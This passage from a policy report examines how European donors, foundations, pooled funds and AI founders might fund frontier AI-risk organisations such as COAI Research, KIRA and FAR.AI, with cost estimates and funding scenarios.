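Europeans who give to reduce AI risk often fund work outside continental Europe. FAR.AI, which received the largest of Founders Pledge's five grants, is in Berkeley, California, according to Longterm Wiki. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is British. Of the $1.16m, only the $301,600 for Future Matters clearly went to an organisation on the continent.

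But an organisation's address does not always show where its work will have an effect. A grant to FAR.AI in California pays for tests that a European regulator needs, while Future Matters in Berlin coordinates groups in the United States and elsewhere. A donor who wants to strengthen enforcement of European law may therefore get more for her money in California than in Berlin. If she wants to help build up European organisations, she should ask where the staff will work.

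Donors who leave the choice to a fund have even less control over where their money goes. Giving What We Can checks the evaluators it relies on. For catastrophic risks, it currently relies on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, based on assessments from 2023. Neither fund exists specifically to support European organisations.

American money also comes to Europe, partly to pay for the advisers themselves. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of organisations that raise or direct money for other charities. Moore puts its budget for groups that promote effective giving at about $7m a year worldwide. In November 2022 it recommended a grant of $2.12m to Effektiv Spenden. Such grants can be very cost-effective, because a platform that costs a few million to run may raise ten times as much. They also mean that a German donor's gift to a German charity may pass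 through an organisation whose staff are paid partly from an American fortune.

Small donors have sometimes found groups on the continent without an adviser's help. The site GiveWiki combined the donation records of 220 people to show which projects experienced donors trusted. It once ranked the Simon Institute in its top three and also listed Pour Demain. Nearly all of its 88 projects worked at least partly on AI safety. The ranking doesn't show how much money either Swiss group received as a result.

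### The price of one researcher

COAI Research, a non-profit in Nuremberg, asks donors directly for money. It works on alignment, safety evaluation, governance and public engagement. Its *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* sets a goal of €210,000 for 2026, made up of €90,000 for each of two PhD posts and €30,000 for running costs.

People who give at least €10,000 a year may join COAI's supporters' circle. COAI offers them information about its research, occasional briefings, conversations with the researchers and, if they wish, a mention on its website. It stresses that none of this is a service in return for the gift, presumably so that the money still counts as a donation for tax purposes. German donors can deduct their gifts, so a €10,000 gift would normally cost someone with a 42% marginal tax rate about €5,800.

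Nine members giving the minimum would pay for one post and 21 would cover the whole goal, but it would take far more ordinary donors. Deutscher Spendenrat's *Bilanz des Helfens* (2026), a survey of private giving in Germany, found that the average gift in 2025 was €46 and that donors gave nearly six times a year, or about €270 each. To employ one doctoral student, COAI would need everything that more than 300 such donors gave to charity. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so if €90,000 covers only one year, the same people would have to keep giving.

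How much COAI has raised this way is unknown, but other appeals suggest that funding even one post would be an achievement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8m from small donors and $1.6m in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, against a goal of $6m. If COAI raised 5% of what those small donors gave, it would have around €80,000, slightly less than the cost of one post. Even that may be optimistic, since COAI is much less famous than MIRI and CeSIA's appeal on Manifund still had no pledges with a month to go.

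MIRI later received $10m from Dustin Moskovitz, more than five times what all its small donors had given. The Center on Long-Term Risk in London, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, sought $400,000 (roughly €350,000) towards its 2026 budget. That is about two-thirds more than COAI's goal, but a large funder could cover it with a single modest grant.

### Freedom, volatility and the same few advisers

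Small gifts are still more useful than their size suggests, because they usually come with few conditions. COAI can use donations across all four of its areas of work and change its plans without a programme manager's approval. Mercator's fixed-term project grants are much less flexible. A small team could use €30,000 in unrestricted donations to pay its rent or keep a researcher on between grants.

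Local donors can also give an organisation some political standing. A Bavarian politician might find it hard to dismiss COAI, a Nuremberg laboratory, as an American billionaire's project if twenty people from the region paid for it and let it publish their names. Giving through a pooled fund loses much of this advantage, because a recipient such as Future Matters can't name the individual donors behind its grant.

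The money is also unreliable. Private giving in Germany fell by 9%, or €463m, in 2025, according to the Deutscher Spendenrat. Effektiv Spenden nevertheless grew by about 40% after a couple of flat years, although the euro's rise against the dollar probably explains a little of that. The Spendenrat also found that donors gave 24% of the year's total in December, but a laboratory with two employees needs to know before then whether it can pay them.

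Most "small donor" money also comes from people who give much more than €46. Moore reports that a small share of donors gives much of the money at almost all these organisations. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, its donors who give between $10,000 and $100,000 contribute more in total than any other group. COAI's threshold is therefore well chosen, but if one of nine circle members left, COAI would lose a ninth of the funding for a post.

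Even a large group of donors may have a narrow range of opinions about what to fund. Across all causes, Moore lists only nine public-facing evaluators and grant-makers with at least three people doing this work, and says that Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk. Several grant-makers also work on the subject, including Coefficient Giving, Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic. Thousands of European donors could follow advice from a few dozen people, many of whom know one another.

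Advisers also tend to direct people to their own funds. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation advice* offers guidance on AI risk even to small donors, with a focus on preventing suffering on an enormous scale, and recommends the foundation's own fund to anyone who is unsure. Its staff may well be right that the fund is the best choice, but someone giving €100 can hardly check. FAR.AI's appeal to donors, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, cites endorsements from both Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving. These advisers are closely connected, so a newcomer might wrongly take their endorsements as independent.

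EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announced that a Transformative AI Fund would replace that fund, which had been one of the main places where small donors could give to reduce catastrophic risks. The new fund may suit donors who care about AI better than the old one did. But any platform that recommended the old fund now has to decide whether to trust its successor, and few evaluators are available to check it.

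## Could European donors sustain the field by themselves?

Running twenty frontier-risk organisations with ten staff each would cost about €23.4m a year, just over a thousandth of what endowed foundations in Europe give away. The money therefore exists, but many foundations can spend only in one region or on fixed purposes, and Europe's newest technology fortunes consist mostly of unsold shares.

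### What would twenty organisations cost?

If each employee costs €90,000 a year, including taxes and social insurance, employing 200 people costs €18m. Rent, travel, audits and other overheads add 30%, which brings the total to €23.4m, or €1.17m per organisation.

| | Ten organisations | Twenty | Forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €11.7m | €23.4m | €46.8m |
| Share of what Mercator approved in 2025 | 19% | 38% | 76% |
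| Share of Robert Bosch Stiftung's 2025 spending | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| Multiple of the European AI & Society Fund's average yearly grants | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |

The €90,000 figure is realistic. A small American grant covered 85% of one analyst's salary costs at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) for four months, which implies about €88,000 for a full year. COAI Research in Nuremberg budgets €90,000 for each of its PhD posts. Its running costs add only a sixth to its pay bill, and if the same were true of the twenty organisations, they would cost €21m.

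The number of staff is much less certain. KIRA received about €175,000 in gifts in 2025, enough to pay for one and a half of the employees in this example, while CFG spent €7.12m, six times the cost of an example organisation. Known gifts to the ten frontier-risk organisations with named donors total roughly €2.5m a year, while ten organisations in the example would cost €11.7m. Donor records are incomplete, so the real gap is smaller, but the field in the example is probably still considerably larger than today's.

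It also leaves out computing power, which laboratories need in huge amounts to train large models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI systems. The Canadian and German governments have promised it 300m Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is roughly €190m, enough to cover the example's total cost for eight years. LawZero will open an office in Berlin, but it will spend part of the money on computing in Canada. European donors could plausibly sustain think tanks and small research teams, but a laboratory like LawZero would need government funding.

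### How much could European donors give?

Philanthropy has traditionally played a smaller part in Europe than in the United States, according to *Unlocking the Potential of EU-Philanthropy Collaboration in Horizon Europe* (Renda, Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Europe has a few large foundations that fund research, some that own companies, some with ties to political parties and many small ones that work in a single area. One of the larger foundations, Compagnia di San Paolo in Turin, has a mandate for local development, so a think tank in Berlin could be ineligible for a grant even with an excellent proposal.

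Philea's *Beyond the myth of big philanthropy* (2026) reports that endowed foundations in 20 countries make grants of about €20.6bn a year, while all public-benefit foundations in 34 countries spend €76bn. The larger total comes from Philea's *The Fabric of Giving 2025*, which covers 175,000 foundations with €516bn in assets. It includes the running costs of museums and hospitals, and money that foundations raise from the public or receive from governments. At least nine of the 34 countries are outside the EU, Switzerland and Norway. The €20.6bn is the better guide for a fundraiser, although foundations have already committed much of it to other causes.

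Foundations can increase their giving to a field quickly once they have a programme for it. Philea (2026) found that environmental grants of at least €25,000 from the same 108 foundations rose by 38.8% between 2021 and 2024, from €1.3bn to €1.9bn in rounded figures. The increase of about €500m would pay for the twenty organisations for two decades. But these foundations were already making environmental grants in 2021, and hardly any traditional foundation has a frontier-risk programme to expand.

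European AI companies have also created new fortunes. Anton Osika and Fabian Hedin, the founders of the Swedish company Lovable, each own about 24% of it. VnExpress, citing Forbes, puts their wealth at roughly $1.6bn each. Mistral's three founders were worth $1.1bn each in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France*, 2025). The company's value had barely changed by the following April, when it was nearly $14bn (Ostrovsky, *Mistral*, 2026). Together, the five founders have about $6.5bn, or €5.7bn at $1.15 to the euro.

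An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need €585m to fund the twenty organisations permanently, about a tenth of what these five people own on paper. However, a founder has to sell her shares in a private company before she can fund researchers with them, and the price may change before she finds a buyer. The 80% of their equity that Anthropic's founders had promised to charity was worth nearly $80bn in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). It was worth about $112bn at the listing price a few weeks later, and a similar fall could reduce its value by tens of billions just as quickly.

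The venture capital going into European AI companies is even less useful to charities. It rose from just over $10bn in 2024 to around $17.5bn, according to Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*, but the companies have to spend it on engineers and computing. It produces money for donations only if a company succeeds and its owners sell.

Ordinary people give more than foundations do. Philea cites an estimate of €52bn a year from individuals in the same 20 countries, but they are very hard to organise around a new cause. Funding the twenty organisations would take everything that about 87,000 average German donors give to charity. The roughly 20,000 people who record their gifts with Giving What We Can are more promising, since they already choose charities on evidence. However, they give just over $80m a year worldwide to all causes, and the twenty organisations would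 need a third of that.

A combination of donors looks more realistic. The amounts below are guesses about what each could give to organisations on the continent, and only Jan Beckers has promised anything on this scale.

| Donor | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Beckers | €50m over seven years, all spent on the continent | €7.1m |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | 2% of its 2025 spending | €3.9m |
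| Stiftung Mercator | 5% of what it approved in 2025 | €3.1m |
| Jaan Tallinn | The same as in his 2025 round | €1.7m |
| Small donors | A generous guess | €1.0m |
| Total | | €16.8m |

These donors would cover 72% of the cost of twenty organisations. Without the two foundations, the total falls to €9.8m, still 84% of the cost of ten organisations. A few wealthy Europeans could therefore fund almost all of a field not much bigger than today's, but a field of twenty organisations would need traditional foundations or several more founders. The result depends most on Beckers. If he spent his €50m in three years, the total would rise to about €26m a year, more than enough for twenty organisations, but his money would be gone by the fourth year.

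### A frontier-risk programme in an existing fund

The cheapest way to involve traditional foundations would be a frontier-risk programme within the European AI & Society Fund. The Fund already has 18 partners, a grants team and experience of running single-theme programmes. It set aside €4m for Making Regulation Work, which helped campaigners test new digital laws and demand redress, according to the Fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*. Civitates, a pooled fund for democracy, has gone further by dividing its work into three sub-funds, one for civic power, one for technology and democracy, and one for the media. The Network of European Foundations' *State of Play* (2026), an update on pooled funds, puts the Civitates budget at about €6m for 2026.

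The programme would need a donor with new money, a staff member who can judge the proposals and the agreement of the Fund's partners, whose co-chairs are Mercator and Luminate. It would also have to compete for the attention of the Fund's staff, who are already researching new programmes on climate, labour and the social fabric. With €1m a year, the programme could not quite pay for one organisation of ten people, but it could give eight small groups €125,000 each. A grant of that size would equal most of KIRA's gift income in 2025.

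The partners might refuse because the Fund has been so critical of frontier-risk donors. If they agreed, staff who know digital rights best would still tend to favour applicants they understand, and money meant for testing dangerous models might instead pay for complaints about public chatbots. A written definition of eligible work and a couple of outside assessors would reduce this risk. Fundraisers could also approach Civitates, whose partners have begun to discuss what it should do after its current strategy ends in 2028.

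### A new European fund

A new pooled fund could choose its own purpose and staff. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a European fund specifically for frontier risk. Neither RAISE, the European Commission's scheme for AI in science, nor the $400m public-interest foundation launched in Paris in 2025 has that purpose. Astralis does fund frontier-risk work and has a Swedish arm, so the founders of a new fund would have to explain why donors shouldn't join Astralis instead. They could distinguish their fund by publicly naming its European donors and reserving its grants for the continent.

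European foundations do start pooled funds, but these are usually small. Thirteen foundations, including Compagnia di San Paolo and the King Baudouin Foundation, support the Alliance for Socially Engaged Arts, which has €2.24m for a two-and-a-half-year pilot. NEF describes seven such funds that work in Europe, for causes that also include migration, gender equality and the Balkans. Their budgets total about €18m a year, so a fund that paid for all twenty frontier-risk organisations would be larger than the seven combined.

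A frontier-risk fund would also need an implausible number of partners. Civitates has 34, and if its whole budget comes from them, they give an average of about €176,000 a year. At that rate, the new fund would need more than 130 partners to raise €23.4m. Many small contributions would not help much either. Civitates wants partners to give at least €100,000 a year and plans to reduce smaller contributions from 18% to 5% of its budget.

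A fund of €5m a year with one large donor is more realistic. Britain's Alignment Project uses a similar model. The government's AI Security Institute selects the research, and a non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant from OpenAI. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1m, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. On the continent, Beckers could be the main donor, as the government is in Britain. But if he supplied most of the money and made the final decisions on grants, the fund would add little to what his own foundation already does, so he would have to give up some control to attract other donors.

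European law makes a shared fund harder to run. In 2012 the Commission proposed a European Foundation Statute, a legal form that would have given foundations equal tax treatment across the EU. Renda and colleagues report that complying with separate national rules was estimated to cost up to €100m a year. Member states were reluctant, however, and the Commission withdrew the plan. A fund based in Brussels or Berlin would still have to check foreign recipients much as Mercator does. It could also lose its administrator, as the AI Safety Fund did less than two years after it began, when the industry's Frontier Model Forum took over. A new fund should therefore name an independent successor to its administrator in its founding agreement.

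### Matching grants from an American funder

If an American funder matched European donations euro for euro, European donors would have to give only €11.7m for the twenty organisations. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered such matches to encourage its grantees to find other donors. Anthropic has added three dollars for each dollar its early employees donated, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). At that rate, Europeans would need to give only about €5.9m.

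A matching offer adds to the effect of a donor's gift only if the funder would keep its money when nobody else gives. If Coefficient Giving would support SaferAI anyway, a European donor who gives €100,000 in response to the match adds €100,000 to the field, not €200,000. The donor may still value giving SaferAI a second source of income, but the funder should say what it would do without the match.

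Matching also can't create a domestic funding base if it continues forever, because the organisations would still need American grants to survive. The American share could shrink on a fixed timetable, for example from half in the first year to a third in the second, a quarter in the third and nothing from the fourth. For the twenty organisations, the European contribution would then have to rise from €11.7m to €15.6m, €17.6m and €23.4m. The plan is most likely to fail in the fourth year, when European donors would have to find nearly €6m more than the year before. A slower timetable would help, and organisations could delay permanent hiring until they have commitments for the later years.

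The EU could also match donations. Renda and colleagues recommend that the EU's next research programme include a "Philanthropy Co-Investment Fund" or matching facility, which could support university research on deceptive models, though probably not lobbying or campaigns. The Wellcome Trust, a large British foundation that already works with the EU on medical research, paid for the study, and the team interviewed only five philanthropic organisations. The proposal is therefore better evidence of what some large foundations want than of what the EU will do.

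Foundations can act before a new facility exists. The Commission gives a "Seal of Excellence" to good research proposals that it can't afford to fund, and Compagnia di San Paolo has used the label to find projects in Piedmont. A foundation with no AI expertise could use it to find safety research that independent experts have already assessed. Foundations could also offer joint prizes. The Commission, the Gates Foundation and the drug company Merck each put up €1m for innovations in maternal health, and each paid its own award, which avoided the legal difficulty of putting private money into the EU's budget. An American funder and a German foundation could run a joint competition for AI model tests in the same way.

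### Pledges that fall due when founders sell

Founders could pledge part of their proceeds before they sell their companies. Osika and Hedin have each pledged to donate 50%, according to VnExpress. If they sold a tenth of their shares at the current value and gave half of the proceeds to charity, they would donate $160m before tax. If a tenth of that went to frontier-risk groups on the continent, the $16m (about €14m) would run the twenty organisations for seven months. However, each sale would provide this money only once, and Osika and Hedin could give to other causes instead.

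Donors with similar pledges have paid large sums, though much less than they promised. At one point, members of Founders Pledge had pledged over $10bn and donated more than $950m. Donations had passed $2bn by the organisation's tenth anniversary in 2025, according to its *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of*. Founders Pledge reports that members pledged another $1.5bn and donated $359m that year. Many founders haven't sold their companies yet and some companies will fail, so unpaid pledges aren't necessarily broken ones. Most of the money members donate goes to causes other than catastrophic AI risk.

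Even after a founder gives money away, it may take years to reach a charity. Fortune (2026) reports that billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, have put roughly 80% of their donations into private foundations and donor-advised funds. A spokesperson for the Giving Pledge called the underlying study misleading because it leaves out gifts to foundations. Foundations eventually spend this money, but a think tank with three months of reserves can't wait years for it.

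A useful pledge would therefore not only state a percentage but also bind the founder legally, set a deadline for payment after a sale and reserve a share for particular work. Many founders would dislike such terms, especially before they know what their company is worth. Anthropic's founders haven't accepted them. Sataua reports that their pledge is voluntary and that they can revoke it. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that they have named no recipients or dates. A European founder who expects to sell in several years could promise a smaller amount now, such as €200,000 a year from income, and add the larger sum later.

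### Would European money make the field more independent?

A domestic funding base could replace one small group of donors with another. In the combination above, Beckers alone supplies 42% of the money. He could change his mind as easily as Dustin Moskovitz could, and an organisation that depends on him is no more independent because he lives in Germany. European AI founders would have the same conflict of interest as Anthropic's founders, since their wealth grows with the industry that their grantees would examine.

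The objection holds for founders but is weaker for a mixed donor base. Mercator's money comes from an old merchant family, the Postcode Loterij's from ticket sales and a small donor's from her salary. These sources are unlikely to fail together. American funding for frontier-risk work depends heavily on technology shares and faces political pressure at home. According to Olson, the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement with which many of these donors have ties. European organisations would be safer with some income that neither a fall in AI shares nor a hostile American government could cut off. A simple rule would be that no donor, European or otherwise, supplies more than a third of an organisation's budget.

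Digital-rights groups have reason to worry about a frontier-risk programme at the European AI & Society Fund. The Fund's latest renewals for 14 organisations cost about €900,000 a year, so a €1m programme paid for from existing money could displace the entire round. The new programme should start only with additional donations, and the Fund could publish its digital-rights spending each year so that grantees could check that it hadn't been cut. These steps would protect grantees from reallocation within the Fund, but a partner could still quietly move its next contribution to the new programme. The Fund could ask partners to maintain their existing gifts as a condition of joining it.

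Some people in the field would reply that independence matters less than the total amount of money, and the figures support them. Coefficient Giving committed $352m in August 2026, enough to run the twenty organisations for 13 years. At the listing price, the 5% of shares that Anthropic plans to put into its public benefit fund would be worth $75bn. If the fund spent 1% of that a year on frontier-risk work, that would be nearly 28 times the annual cost of the twenty organisations. Anthropic hasn't said that the fund will do this, and one of the uses it has suggested is help with AI's effects on jobs, Olson reports. Still, a European fundraiser who spends three years seeking a €100,000 grant from a foundation could probably have raised more in America in much less time.

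For technical research, total funding probably does matter more than its source. An experiment on deceptive models gives the same result whether the money came from San Francisco or Essen, if the funder doesn't interfere. For groups that lobby governments or place staff in ministries, the source of the money can determine whether anyone listens or whether the placement is possible. Those groups would also cost much less to support. If half of the twenty organisations did policy work, European donors could supply just over half of those policy groups' budgets for about €6m a year. That is the size of Civitates, and less than Beckers would spend each year at his slowest pace. American donors could continue to pay for most of the laboratories.

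### Signs of progress

The clearest sign of change would be a traditional foundation giving a frontier-risk organisation at least €100,000 a year for three years towards its general costs. Such a grant would show that the foundation's board had accepted the subject and expected to keep funding it. Mercator has already funded AlgorithmWatch on these terms. A second grant to the same frontier-risk organisation would be stronger evidence, because the foundation would have seen the work and decided to continue.

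KIRA's future entries in the German lobby register will show whether it is becoming less dependent on a single donor. In 2025 Beckers's foundation supplied about two-thirds of the gifts KIRA received. If that share fell below half while KIRA's income grew, and another foundation appeared among the larger donors, the mixed funding base would be working on a small scale. If the share and KIRA's income both fell, it would only mean that Beckers had given less.

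Beckers's own payments are worth watching for the same reason. At his slowest pace, his foundation should pay out about €7m a year, and a public list of recipients would show how much stays on the continent. For founders like Osika and Hedin, a share sale followed by grants to named organisations would be much stronger evidence of funding than a new pledge. If a pooled fund advertised for someone to run a frontier-risk programme, that would suggest it had the money, since funds rarely hire before they do.

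Much of this will be hard to see unless foundations publish more about their grants. Germany expects to open a national register of foundations in 2028, but according to Philea it will cover names, locations and governance, which won't show who received a grant. British foundations already have a common format for publishing their grants, and anyone can search those grants on the GrantNav website. If Mercator, Robert Bosch Stiftung and Fondation de France adopted a similar format, a researcher could find their frontier-risk grants in minutes, or confirm that there were none.
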